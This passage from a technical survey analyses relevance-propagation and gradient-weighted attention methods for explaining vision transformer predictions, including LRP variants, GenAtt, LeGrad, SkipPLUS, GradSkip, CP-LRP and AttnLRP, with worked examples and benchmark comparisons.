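and the term for each pixel is its relevance. A good root resembles the original image but lacks the object. If the class is "building", it could be the same photograph with the building blurred out.

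Such a root is hard to find for a whole network. The search is slow, and Bach and colleagues note that it can end at an image that a person can't tell from the original, so the difference between the two is uninformative. The expansion also leaves out the higher-order terms. Montavon and colleagues tried the expansion on a network that detects a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9, and a large part of the relevance disappeared.

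Their alternative, deep Taylor decomposition, expands each neuron separately. For h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the nearest roots lie on the line x₁ = x₂, and each point on it divides the relevance differently. Expanding around (0, 0) gives x₁ a relevance of 3 and x₂ a relevance of −2, as in the basic rule. Expanding around (1.5, 1.5) gives 1.5 and −0.5, as with γ = 1, and (2, 2) gives 1 and 0, as in the positive-only rule. The closest root, (2.5, 2.5), gives each input 0.5. Montavon and colleagues use the closest root for inputs that can take any value.

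Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a root for the expansion. For inputs that cannot be negative, such as ReLU outputs, Montavon and colleagues search for a root by reducing only the inputs with positive weights, which leads to the positive-only rule. They prove that this rule conserves relevance and never produces a negative score, but only for networks with a single ReLU layer whose biases are zero or negative. For deeper networks, they have to assume a form for the function that links a layer's activations to the relevance above it. Transformers are even further from these conditions because their tokens have negative components and their feed-forward layers usually use activations other than ReLU.

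The LRP rules still apply to a transformer's linear layers. According to Bach and colleagues, LRP works directly wherever a neuron is some function of a sum with one term per input. Attention and layer normalisation do not meet this condition. Skip connections do, but they can inflate the relevance scores.

### Skip connections: two large branches, a small sum

Chefer and colleagues prove that the basic rule conserves relevance at a skip connection, but they also show why conservation isn't enough. Suppose one component of a token has the value 100 before a block, and the block adds −99, leaving 1. If this new value has a relevance of 1, the basic rule assigns 100 to the skip connection and −99 to the block. The total is still 1, but the map now depends on the difference between two numbers about a hundred times larger. A similar cancellation in an earlier block could enlarge them again,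 and ViT-B/16 has 24 skip connections.

An ordinary ε does not help, because the sum of 1 is not close to zero. The γ-rule with γ = 1 would reduce the two relevances to 1.98 and −0.98. Chefer and colleagues constructed their example to show that scores can explode, and we cannot infer from it how often a trained model comes close to this case.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, proposed another solution for ResNets, the convolutional networks that made skip connections common. Their ratio-based splitting uses absolute values. If s is the output of the skip connection and m the output of the block,

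R_skip = |s| / (|s| + |m|) · R and R_block = |m| / (|s| + |m|) · R

For 100 and −99, this gives 0.503 and 0.497. Neither branch can ever receive more relevance than there was to divide.

Ratio-based splitting divides relevance by absolute values at every skip connection, so it loses the sign of each contribution. The block lowered the value by 99 but receives positive relevance, almost as much as the skip connection. Bach and colleagues had already used this kind of division as a warning example in 2015. It conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the output, which they considered unrealistic for many classification problems.

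Otsuki and colleagues tested ratio-based splitting on a ResNet50 with 1,000 ImageNet images. Their main measure, the insertion-deletion score, is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image and deletion removes them from the full one, both starting with the highest-scoring pixels. Ratio-based splitting scored 0.545, compared with 0.517 for giving each branch half. The conventional LRP they used as a baseline scored 0.011, and Grad-CAM scored 0.371.

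Most of the lead over Grad-CAM may come from rounding the map. Otsuki and colleagues round it to eight levels before scoring because the raw relevance concentrates too much on irrelevant regions. In a separate test, rounding raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510. Without it, LRP was about level with Grad-CAM, although this test apparently did not use the best version of the splitting. Rounding also changes the total relevance, so the conservation they confirmed on 100 images holds before rounding but not necessarily for the finished map.

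They leave transformers to future work. The method could be applied to them unchanged because the additions are the same, but the ResNet results don't show how it would perform when both branches contain many negative values.

### Matrix products: counting the same contribution twice

A linear layer multiplies its input by weights that are fixed after training. Attention instead multiplies two matrices that both depend on the image, the attention weights and the values, so LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between them.

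Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the product, 2, has a relevance of 2. Treating either factor as fixed gives all the relevance to the other, so applying the basic rule to both assigns a total relevance of 4 instead of 2. Achtibat and colleagues prove that this doubling also occurs for whole matrices and under the positive-only rule.

An attention head also multiplies the queries by the keys. If the relevance assigned to the attention weights passes through the softmax unchanged, this second product doubles it again. The head then returns three times the relevance it received, one part to the values and two to the queries and keys.

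In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) analysed the whole head under Gradient × Input, including the softmax. Under a simplifying assumption, the surplus or deficit depends on the covariance between the tokens and their matching scores, the scaled dot products of queries and keys. This covariance is unlikely to be zero because the matching scores are computed from the tokens. It also varies from head to head, so some heads count for too much in the explanation and others for too little, which a single correction to the total at the end can't fix.

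The doubling is easy to correct by giving each factor half of the relevance. Another option is to treat the attention weights as constants, which makes the operation linear but gives the queries and keys no relevance.

### The softmax: an output without an input

Unlike a linear layer without a bias, the softmax returns nonzero outputs when all its inputs are zero. If all of a token's matching scores are zero, each of ViT-B/16's 197 tokens still gets an attention weight of 1/197. This part of the output does not come from any input, so a linear expansion has to assign it to a bias term.

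In the earlier attention example, the matching scores 2, 1 and 0 produced a first weight of 0.67. Multiplying each score by its gradient gives contributions of 0.45, −0.16 and 0 to this weight. The unrounded contributions add up to 0.28, leaving 0.38 for the bias. More than half of the attention weight is therefore not attributed to any matching score.

Distributing the bias equally over the inputs would enforce conservation. Each score would then receive another 0.13, including the third, whose value is zero. But to pass relevance back to the query and key that produced the third score, the basic rule divides by the score itself. Dividing 0.13 by zero is undefined, and dividing it by a tiny ε gives a very large result. Passing each attention weight's relevance straight back to the score at the same position has the same weakness. A third option is to leave out the bias and divide by the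 sum of the input contributions alone, but this sum can have the opposite sign to the output, which would reverse the signs of all the relevances.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the first two remedies on the language model LLaMA 2-7b, using their own rules everywhere except in the softmax. When the model answered a question about the height that the 1922 Everest expedition reached, the relevances grew so large that the heat map over the text looked like random noise. Their own softmax rule assigns the bias its share of the relevance, since they argue that the softmax produces an output even when its inputs are all zero.

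### Layer normalisation: nearly everything goes to the bias

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's components and divides the result by √(Var + ε), where Var is their variance and ε is a small constant, unrelated to the ε of the ε-rule, that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean is linear and causes no difficulty, but the division does because the divisor depends on the input.

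Ali and colleagues show that under Gradient × Input the fraction of the relevance that remains after this step is

1 − Var / (Var + ε)

With a variance of 1 and the common setting ε = 10⁻⁶, this is about one millionth, and the bias term of the expansion absorbs the rest.

The reason is that normalisation removes scale. Doubling all components of a token leaves its normalised version practically unchanged, so the products of each component and its gradient must add up to almost zero. For example, a simplified normalisation that only divides a vector by its length turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). If the class score is the first component, 0.6, the relevances of the two inputs are 0.384 and −0.384. The second input gets a negative score because increasing it would lengthen the vector and so reduce the first component of the result. If the length, 5, is treated as a constant, the relevances are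 0.6 and 0, which add up to the class score, so conservation holds.

As the example shows, individual scores can be large even when their total vanishes. In ViT-B/16, the total collapses near the start of the backward pass, because no skip connection bypasses the final normalisation of the class token, which comes after the last block. Relevance can bypass the normalisation inside a block through the skip connection. Later LRP methods for transformers, including those of Ali and Achtibat, avoid the collapse by treating the divisor as a constant.

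### The first attempts

Achtibat and colleagues credit *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017) with being the first to apply the standard LRP rules to attention layers, in a model that was not yet a transformer. As far as Achtibat and colleagues know, Ding and colleagues used the basic rule on matrix products, which doubles the relevance. Ding and colleagues did not discuss the softmax explicitly, but they skipped all non-linear activation functions, so relevance presumably passed through the softmax unchanged.

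Voita and colleagues adapted LRP to the transformer in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) to find out which attention heads matter for a translation. They stopped the backward pass at the layer whose heads they were studying, which gave them one relevance score per head. Because the pass never reached the input words, this method can't produce a heat map. Chefer and colleagues also note that nobody evaluated the head scores directly.

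A second version, by Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), also assigned relevance to the input words. It expanded both the softmax and layer normalisation around the actual input and distributed the bias equally, a remedy that can make relevances explode. For matrix products it used the positive-only rule, which does not conserve relevance there. Chefer and colleagues restored conservation by rescaling the relevance of the two factors, but they too passed relevance through the softmax unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues found both methods numerically unstable in preliminary experiments and left them out of their comparison.

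## Weighting attention by relevance and gradients

Chefer and colleagues used their relevance scores to weight the attention maps, rather than as a finished map, and then combined the weighted maps across layers much as rollout does. In their method, known as Transformer Attribution, two patches with the same attention weight can receive very different scores, and the scores change with the class being explained.

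### Transformer Attribution, step by step

The relevance pass starts with 1 for the class being explained and 0 for every other class. In linear layers, it follows a version of the positive-only rule. Because a transformer's activations can be negative, this version keeps every input whose product with its weight is positive, even when both are negative.

At a skip connection or a matrix product, the relevance has to go to two inputs, u and v. The basic rule first gives them the scores Rᵘ and Rᵛ. Let Sᵤ and Sᵥ be the sums of these scores, and S the total relevance that arrived from above. The method then rescales the scores of u to

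R̄ᵘ = Rᵘ · |Sᵤ| / (|Sᵤ| + |Sᵥ|) · S / Sᵤ

and those of v in the same way. At a matrix product, each factor ends up with half of S, so the doubling disappears.

For the skip connection of 100 and the block of −99, this gives the same shares as ratio-based splitting, about 0.503 and 0.497, so the block again receives positive relevance even though it lowers the value. Chefer and colleagues prove that both totals stay between 0 and S, inclusive.

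The bound applies only to the total of each branch, not to its individual scores. Suppose a token has two components. The skip connection carries relevance scores of 100 and −97, and the block adds −99 and 98, so each component ends with a relevance of 1.

| | Basic rule | Total | After rescaling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connection | 100, −97 | 3 | 50, −48.5 | 1.5 |
| Block | −99, 98 | −1 | 49.5, −49 | 0.5 |

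Both totals are now within bounds, but the individual scores are still around 50. The rescaling also reversed every sign in the block, because the block's total was negative. This may contribute to the numerical instability that Achtibat and colleagues reported.

The pass gives each attention weight in block b a relevance, and these form the matrix R_b. An ordinary backward pass gives the gradient G_b = ∂y/∂A_b, which is the change in the class score y per unit of each attention weight. The method combines the two:

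Ā_b = I + mean over heads of (G_b ⊙ R_b)⁺

C = Ā₁₂ · … · Ā₂ · Ā₁

Here ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative entries with zero. The class token's row of C holds the patch scores. The gradient is positive wherever slightly more attention would raise the class score, which makes the map class-specific.

Chefer and colleagues set negative products to zero before averaging over heads. This discards negative evidence and can even make a patch that counts against the class appear to support it. For example, if a patch has a product of +0.3 in one head and −0.5 in another, the average is −0.1, which counts slightly against the class. Setting the negative product to zero first raises the average to 0.15, which counts as evidence for the class. Chefer and colleagues had criticised rollout for not letting opposing contributions cancel, but their own method prevents cancellation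 between heads.

The feed-forward layers affect the explanation map only indirectly. The relevance and the gradient both pass through them on the way to an attention map, so these layers influence the weights, but they contribute no matrix of their own to the product C.

### Results, and which part earns them

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on a ViT-Base model with 16×16 patches. They ran the perturbation tests on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and the segmentation test on 4,276 images with labelled outlines. All figures are percentages, and the perturbation columns give the area under the curve for the predicted class.

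| Method | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Negative perturbation (higher is better) | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last block | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| LRP, down to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| LRP, down to the last attention map | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

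Transformer Attribution comes first in every column. Its lead over rollout is only 3 points in positive perturbation and 1 point in negative perturbation, but 6.5 points in segmentation.

Plain LRP barely outperforms a random order, with only 1.55 points between the areas under its two perturbation curves. This is weak evidence about LRP in general, because the baseline used the standard rules without any of the corrections for transformers. It also propagated relevance all the way to the pixels, whereas the version that stops at the last block's attention map did about as well as rollout.

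Explaining the true class instead of the predicted one improves the positive area of Transformer Attribution from 17.03 to 16.04. The areas of both LRP versions change by at most 0.01, which fits the finding that their maps are nearly the same for every class.

An ablation, in which parts of the method are missing or replaced, shows where the gain comes from:

| Variant | Positive perturbation | Negative perturbation | Segmentation overlap |
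|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Attention weights in place of the gradient | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| Last block only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| Second block only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |

Most of the improvement comes from weighting the last block's attention map by relevance and gradient, which raises overlap from 46.4% to 59.9%. Including the other eleven blocks adds only 2 points. Replacing the gradient with the attention weights also lowers overlap by only about 2 points, so relevance seems to account for most of the gain from weighting. But the ablation doesn't include the opposite variant, which keeps the gradient and drops the relevance.

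### Dropping the relevance

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, supplied this variant as a method of its own, which Mehri calls GenAtt. It starts with R = I and updates R at each layer, from the first to the last:

Ā = mean over heads of (G ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + Ā · R

Since R + ĀR = (I + Ā)R, the result is the same kind of product as before, with the attention weights A in place of their relevance. GenAtt needs only the attention maps and their gradients, not a propagation rule for each type of layer.

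The simplification also made the method usable for more models. In some transformers, one set of tokens attends to another, as when words attend to image patches or an object detector's candidate objects attend to the encoded image. Transformer Attribution had no rules for this kind of attention. GenAtt adds a second relevance matrix, which starts at zero and records how much each token in one set has drawn from the tokens in the other.

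Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient applies Gradient × Input to attention weights instead of pixels. In the earlier example with patches A, B and C, the gradients are the effects at full weight, +0.5, −2.0 and +8.0. Multiplying them by the attention weights gives the contributions that the raw attention map ranked wrongly, 0.3, −0.6 and 0.8. GenAtt gives the correct contributions for A and C, but setting negative values to zero gives B the same score as a patch with no effect.

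A less visible problem is how GenAtt combines the layers. Chefer and colleagues note that gradient weighting typically makes the accumulated attention values small, while the identity matrix keeps its full weight of 1. Suppose the class token attends to p2 in layer 2 with a weighted entry of 0.02, and p2 attends to p1 in layer 1, also with 0.02. This route adds 0.0004 to p1's score, while direct attention from the class token with an entry of 0.02 would add fifty times as much. With entries this small, the map is close to a plain sum of the class token's own rows, and p2 is credited with information that came from p1. The layer-1 gradient already measures the effect on the final class score through all later layers, so there is no good reason to shrink the layer-1 contribution again. Chefer and colleagues rescale the accumulated values so that each row sums to one for attention between two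 sets of tokens, but not for a plain vision transformer.

What does the missing relevance pass cost? Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, compared both methods on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, along with a method of their own, also called LeGrad:

| Method | Positive, predicted class | Negative, predicted class | Positive, true class | Negative, true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
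| Rollout | 20.06 | 53.10 | 20.06 | 53.10 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.01 | 54.19 | 16.36 | 55.09 |
| GenAtt | 17.30 | 54.68 | 16.75 | 55.70 |
| LeGrad | 15.20 | 54.72 | 14.13 | 56.43 |

GenAtt does slightly worse than Transformer Attribution in positive perturbation and slightly better in negative perturbation. For the predicted class, the area between the curves is 37.4 for GenAtt and 37.2 for Transformer Attribution. On this model, the relevance pass therefore brings no improvement that the test can detect, even though relevance had looked like the most important component in the ablation. Relevance and attention seem to be largely interchangeable once the gradient is included. GenAtt is also faster. In a test on 1,000 images, it explained 21 images per second and LRP explained 4.

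GenAtt does well on some models, but Mehri reports that it did worse than baselines such as Grad-CAM on EVA Large, a bigger vision transformer with 14×14 patches.

GenAtt accounts for feed-forward layers only through the gradient. These layers can strengthen, erase or reverse what a token carries, but the gradient captures this only for the layers above an attention map, and only for very small changes around the current input.

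### LeGrad: the gradient alone

Bousselham and colleagues went one step further and removed the attention weights too. Their score for patch j in layer l is

E_l(j) = mean over heads h and reading tokens i of (∂s_l / ∂A_l[h, i, j])⁺

and the map is the average of E_l over all layers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the method adds up layers instead of multiplying them, no route shrinks away. The average also runs over all reading tokens, not just the class token. A patch that matters because other patches read from it therefore gets full credit, which it does not in GenAtt.

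Bousselham and colleagues compute the score s_l by averaging the tokens after layer l and applying the final classifier to this average, as if the network ended there. The gradient therefore depends on the feed-forward layer of block l but not on later blocks. E_3, for example, measures what would make the class more readable after layer 3. Even in the last layer, s_l differs from the class score that a standard ViT-B/16 outputs, which depends on the class token alone. LeGrad thus describes how the class becomes readable in the tokens from layer to layer, and a patch can score highly for information that later blocks discard.

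A gradient also measures sensitivity rather than contribution. In the three-patch example, LeGrad would give A, B and C scores of 0.5, 0 and 8.0. C's score is 16 times A's, although its actual contribution is less than three times as large. If C's attention weight fell from 0.1 to 0.001, C would contribute almost nothing, but its gradient would stay at 8.0 if nothing else changed.

LeGrad nevertheless has the best perturbation scores in the table above, and its lead is clear in positive perturbation. Bousselham and colleagues attribute the difference from GenAtt to attention weights that are high at a few background patches regardless of what the map is meant to explain. GenAtt multiplies the gradients by these weights, so its maps have bright spots at those patches even though the gradients there tend to be small.

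This filter does not always work. With SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, every method Bousselham and colleagues tested, including LeGrad, highlighted the same background regions for any prompt. To remove these regions, they computed a second map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and set the original map to zero wherever the second exceeded 0.8.

They report much larger gains in localisation. On OpenCLIP, another model trained on images with captions, they measured these segmentation scores:

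| Method | Overlap at a threshold of 0.5 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 40.6% | 74.5% |
| GenAtt | 47.5% | 78.3% |
| TextSpan | 40.3% | 81.4% |
| LeGrad | 58.7% | 82.5% |

TextSpan compares the model's intermediate image features with the text and needs no gradients. LeGrad leads it by 18 points in overlap but by only 1 point in average precision, which measures how well a map ranks the pixels without fixing a threshold. Much of LeGrad's advantage in overlap may come from how its values are spread between 0 and 1. If a map has a few very bright spots, rescaling pushes most of the object below the 0.5 threshold even where the ranking is good. In the perturbation tests on the same model, the two methods were about level. LeGrad's overlap of 58.7% is not comparable with Transformer Attribution's 61.95%, which was measured on a different model with a different threshold.

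Like its predecessors, LeGrad discards negative evidence, and an ablation of LeGrad shows the effect. On ViT-L/14, keeping the negative gradients worsened the positive area from 15.23 to 16.80 and the negative area from 54.48 to 52.01. On the larger ViT-H/14, the positive area stayed the same and the negative area fell by about 1.4 points. Discarding negative evidence therefore helps rank patches, but it leaves the reader unable to distinguish a patch that counts against the class from an irrelevant one.

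### SkipPLUS: starting halfway up

LeGrad averages over all layers, although on ViT-B/16 Bousselham and colleagues got better negative perturbation scores with fewer of them. Larger models benefited from more. Mehri makes leaving out the early layers a principle. SkipPLUS is a wrapper that works with any attribution method a:

SkipPLUS(x) = Σ a(f_l, x_l), for l from ⌈L/2⌉ to L − 1

Here L is the number of layers, indexed from zero, x_l is the set of tokens entering layer l, and f_l is the network from layer l onward. Each term treats x_l as the input and distributes the class score over its tokens. For ViT-B/16 there are six terms, one for the tokens entering each of the last six blocks. A related method, PLUS, sums over all layers.

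The motive was that multiplying matrices with small values across layers can shrink the result to almost nothing, while a sum can't vanish in this way. Mehri found that ALTI-Rollout, a rollout-based method, produced nearly all-zero maps on a ViT-Base model and scored below a random map, because it also sets negative entries to zero in every layer. GenAtt did not have this problem on any of the models in the study.

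Skipping the early layers is an empirical choice. Mehri used DecompX, which splits the tokens into contributions and carries these forward to the class score. Its maps were noisy when it started in the first layers and clearer when it started later. Removing the layers from PLUS one by one then suggested two natural starting points, the first layer and the middle one.

Mehri compared the methods on three models (EVA Large, a ViT-Base with 8×8 patches, and a ViT-Base trained on bone X-rays), using tests that remove patches from the input instead of painting over them. DecompX with SkipPLUS did best overall, although PLUS with an attention-weighted form of Gradient × Input was slightly ahead on insertion for EVA Large. Adding SkipPLUS made even plain Gradient × Input one of the better methods. This combination takes little compute, since a single backward pass provides the gradients for all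 layers.

The SkipPLUS wrapper does not itself discard negative evidence or feed-forward layers. With Gradient × Input inside it, patches can have negative scores, and the gradient passes through the feed-forward layers of the upper half. SkipPLUS does leave out everything below the midpoint. In ViT-B/16, it assigns the score of a token entering block 7 to that token's own patch, despite the mixing between tokens in the first six blocks, which rollout was meant to trace. The good test results suggest either that a token in the middle of these models still largely represents its own patch, or that the errors from tracing it further back outweigh the benefit, but they don't show which explanation is correct.

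### GradSkip: splitting by input

Two of rollout's fixed settings survive in most of these methods, namely equal weights for all heads and a fixed weight for the skip connection. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, compute both from the image. Their method, GradSkip, passes a vector R of patch scores backwards from the last layer:

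R_{l−1} = β_l · W_lᵀ R_l + (1 − β_l) · R_l

W_l is an averaged attention map whose rows sum to one, and β_l is the share of the attention path. If β_l were 0.5 and W_l were the plain average over heads, this would be rollout computed from the top layer down, except that GradSkip leaves out the class token and starts from the patch tokens.

Each head's weight in the average is the mean of a gradient measure and a concentration measure. The gradient measure is high if the head attends to tokens with large gradients, and the method sets it to zero for heads below a quarter of the layer's maximum. The concentration measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a head spreads its attention evenly and close to 1 if it focuses on a few tokens. Buratti and colleagues' results support favouring concentrated heads, since using only the most concentrated quarter raised the insertion-deletion score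 by 0.26 on average compared with using all heads, while using the least concentrated quarter lowered it by 0.09.

GradSkip then multiplies each attention weight by the size of the attended token's vector and the size of the reading token's gradient, and rescales the rows. The gradient factor is the same for every entry in a row, so the rescaling cancels it. The vector size remains, so a token with an unusually long vector scores highly even if it holds no evidence for the class.

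The share of the attention path is

β_l = Σ|G_l · O_l| / (Σ|G_l · O_l| + Σ|G_l · O_{l−1}|)

where O_l holds the patch tokens after block l, G_l their gradients, rescaled to the same overall size in every layer, and the sums run over all components. According to Buratti and colleagues, a block that changes little should contribute little. The formula as written does not do this, because O_l is the state after the block and already contains what came through the skip connection. Consider a single component with a value of 4 before the block:

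| Effect of the block | Value after it | β |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the value unchanged | 4 | 0.50 |
| Raises it by 1 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Lowers it by 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

A block that does nothing gets the same share as in rollout, and the block that changes the value most gets the smallest share. Using the size of the block's update, O_l − O_{l−1}, would come closer to the stated aim.

GradSkip sets the first scores in proportion to Σ|G_L| · |O_L| for each patch token, but in a standard ViT-B/16 the gradients of the final patch tokens are zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The implementation must therefore differ from the formulas, for example by taking the tokens from an earlier point. Buratti and colleagues plan to release the code after publication. They acknowledge that leaving out the class token may lose useful information in models that rely on it.

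Their results are strong all the same. On 5,000 ImageNet images, with the average colour in place of removed pixels, they report:

| Method | Insertion-deletion score | Pointing game | Billion operations per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 0.29 | 0.768 | 378 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.861 | 1,003 |
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.868 | 69 |

MUTEX, an earlier method by four of the same researchers, builds masks from the attention maps and needs many forward passes to test them. GradSkip matches it with about a fourteenth of the computation, which is more convincing than GradSkip's small lead in the scores. That lead depends on two settings that Buratti and colleagues tuned on ImageNet validation images, possibly including the test images. Without the head threshold, the insertion-deletion score drops from 0.45 to 0.37, and with the concentration measure alone it drops to 0.33. They tuned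 the competing methods too, but did not compare GradSkip with GenAtt, LeGrad or SkipPLUS.

GradSkip is better suited to SegFormer, a segmentation model with no class token. On ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes, its overlap with the labelled regions was 0.371, compared with 0.241 for MUTEX and 0.147 for Transformer Attribution.

GradSkip handles negative evidence worse than the methods that set it to zero. It takes absolute values for both the starting scores and the split, so a patch token that lowers the class score starts with as much relevance as one that raises it by the same amount. GenAtt would give the opposing patch a zero, while GradSkip can make it one of the brightest on the map. GradSkip also gives the feed-forward layers no path of their own. It makes one split per block, between attention and the skip connection, so the feed-forward layer's effect on a token appears only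 in the size of the token's vector and its gradient.

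## LRP rules made for attention layers

Most methods that weight attention maps score whole patches and discard negative evidence. LRP avoids both limits, but only with rules that stay stable inside an attention layer. Recent LRP work on transformers mostly builds on one of two rule sets, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, which differ in whether they assign relevance to the attention weights or only to the value vectors.

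### CP-LRP: attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues proposed the simpler set, which later papers call CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It treats two quantities as constants: the attention weights in every head, and the divisor √(Var + ε) in every normalisation layer. Both operations are then linear, so the basic rule applies. For one component of a head's output, yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, it gives

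R(vⱼ) = Σᵢ (αᵢⱼvⱼ / yᵢ) · R(yᵢ)

where αᵢⱼ is the weight with which token i reads from token j, and vⱼ is the value it reads. The queries and keys receive nothing, because they affect the output only through the weights.

CP-LRP needs hardly any new code. Software for training neural networks can "detach" a number so that the gradient computation treats it as a constant. When the attention weights and the divisors are detached, Gradient × Input gives the CP-LRP scores in a single backward pass.

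This shortcut does not follow the LRP rule for activation functions, which passes all the relevance to the single input. For example, GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers, returns 0.84 at an input of 1 and has a gradient of 1.08 there, so Gradient × Input multiplies the relevance by 1.29 instead of leaving it unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri et al., 2025) points out that early implementations, including the original one, left out the LRP rule for activation functions.

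Ali and colleagues tested constant attention weights and constant normalisation divisors separately. On short film reviews, they added words to an empty text, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the correct prediction returned. Plain Gradient × Input scored 0.847. Constant attention weights raised this only to 0.855, whereas constant divisors raised it to 0.907, and both together reached 0.908. Most of the improvement therefore came from the change to normalisation. On longer reviews, constant attention weights alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911.

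They also confirmed that the scores add up to roughly the model's output, with small deviations that they attribute to biases. Plain Gradient × Input failed this check badly, and on handwritten digits its totals were almost anticorrelated with the output. The digit experiment was the closest they came to testing a vision transformer. They cut each image into irregular regions and fed them to a graph transformer.

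### AttnLRP: relevance for queries and keys

CP-LRP traces what a head read, but not why it read from those tokens. Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP to include both. For the product of attention weights and values, O = AV, they first divide the relevance of each output among the products that add up to it, then give each factor half:

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε) · R(Oⱼₚ)

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε) · R(Oⱼₚ)

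Here j is the reading token, i the token it reads from, and p a component of the value vector. The product of queries and keys follows the same rule. For a softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, the rule is

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

and for the division step of layer normalisation, each input takes over the relevance of the output at the same position:

R(xᵢ) = R(yᵢ)

The normalisation rule has the same effect as the constant divisor in CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion around a token whose components are all zero. Each normalised component depends only on its own input there, so the rule ignores the dependence on other components that the shared divisor creates at a real token.

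They justify the equal halves with Shapley values. If either factor of a product is zero, the product is zero, so both factors are equally necessary and deserve equal credit. This argument uses zero as the baseline for each attention weight, but the softmax never produces zero.

Suppose the class token reads from two patches with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In one component, the patches have the values 1 and 3, so the output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the output's relevance is also 1.4, the two methods divide that relevance as follows.

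| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value of patch 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Value of patch 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Attention weight of patch 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Attention weight of patch 2 | 0 | 0.3 |

CP-LRP stops there, while AttnLRP continues through the softmax. Matching scores of ln 4 (about 1.39) and 0 would produce these attention weights. The first score then receives a relevance of 1.39 × (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.7), or about −0.22, and the second receives 0. The negative sign is right, because raising the first score would shift attention from the value 3 to the value 1 and lower the output. The query and the key of patch 1 get −0.11 each. Since 0.7 entered the softmax and −0.22 left it, the bias term absorbed 0.92.

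Matching scores of 0 and −ln 4 produce the same attention weights, but the rule now assigns a relevance of 0 to the first score and −0.22 to the second. The total is unchanged, but the negative relevance has moved from patch 1 to patch 2. Adding 10 to both original scores gives relevances of −1.82 and 1.60, with the same total. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the model behaves identically in all three cases.

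How much this matters depends on where the shift comes from. If the key layer's bias adds the same amount to every score, that bias absorbs the extra relevance in the next step, but if the shift comes from a component that all the tokens share, the extra relevance stays on the patches.

Neither method predicts what happens when a patch is removed entirely. Without patch 1, all the attention would go to patch 2, and the output would rise from 1.4 to 3. Without patch 2, it would fall to 1. Patch 1 therefore lowers the output, yet CP-LRP gives it the higher score, and AttnLRP assigns its value and key a combined 0.29, which is still positive. CP-LRP does correctly predict the effect of setting a patch's value to zero while keeping the attention weights fixed, which lowers the output by 0.8 for patch 1 or 0.6 for patch 2.

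The equal split halves the relevance that flows through the values at every attention step, while the skip connections pass relevance on undiminished. Along the value route, a patch whose information reaches the class token in one attention step keeps half of the relevance it would have under CP-LRP, and a patch whose information takes three steps keeps an eighth. Relevance through the queries and keys can change these proportions, but it does not necessarily make up for the loss.

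### Scores on vision transformers

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on 3,200 ImageNet images. They set pixels to zero in both orders and recorded the logit, the class score before the final softmax. The figures below are the areas between the two curves, so higher is better.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
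| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

Gradient-weighted rollout is GenAtt with a filter for extreme attention values. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by hiding random combinations of image regions. Each map used 100 regions and 2,000 samples, which makes KernelSHAP far slower than a single backward pass.

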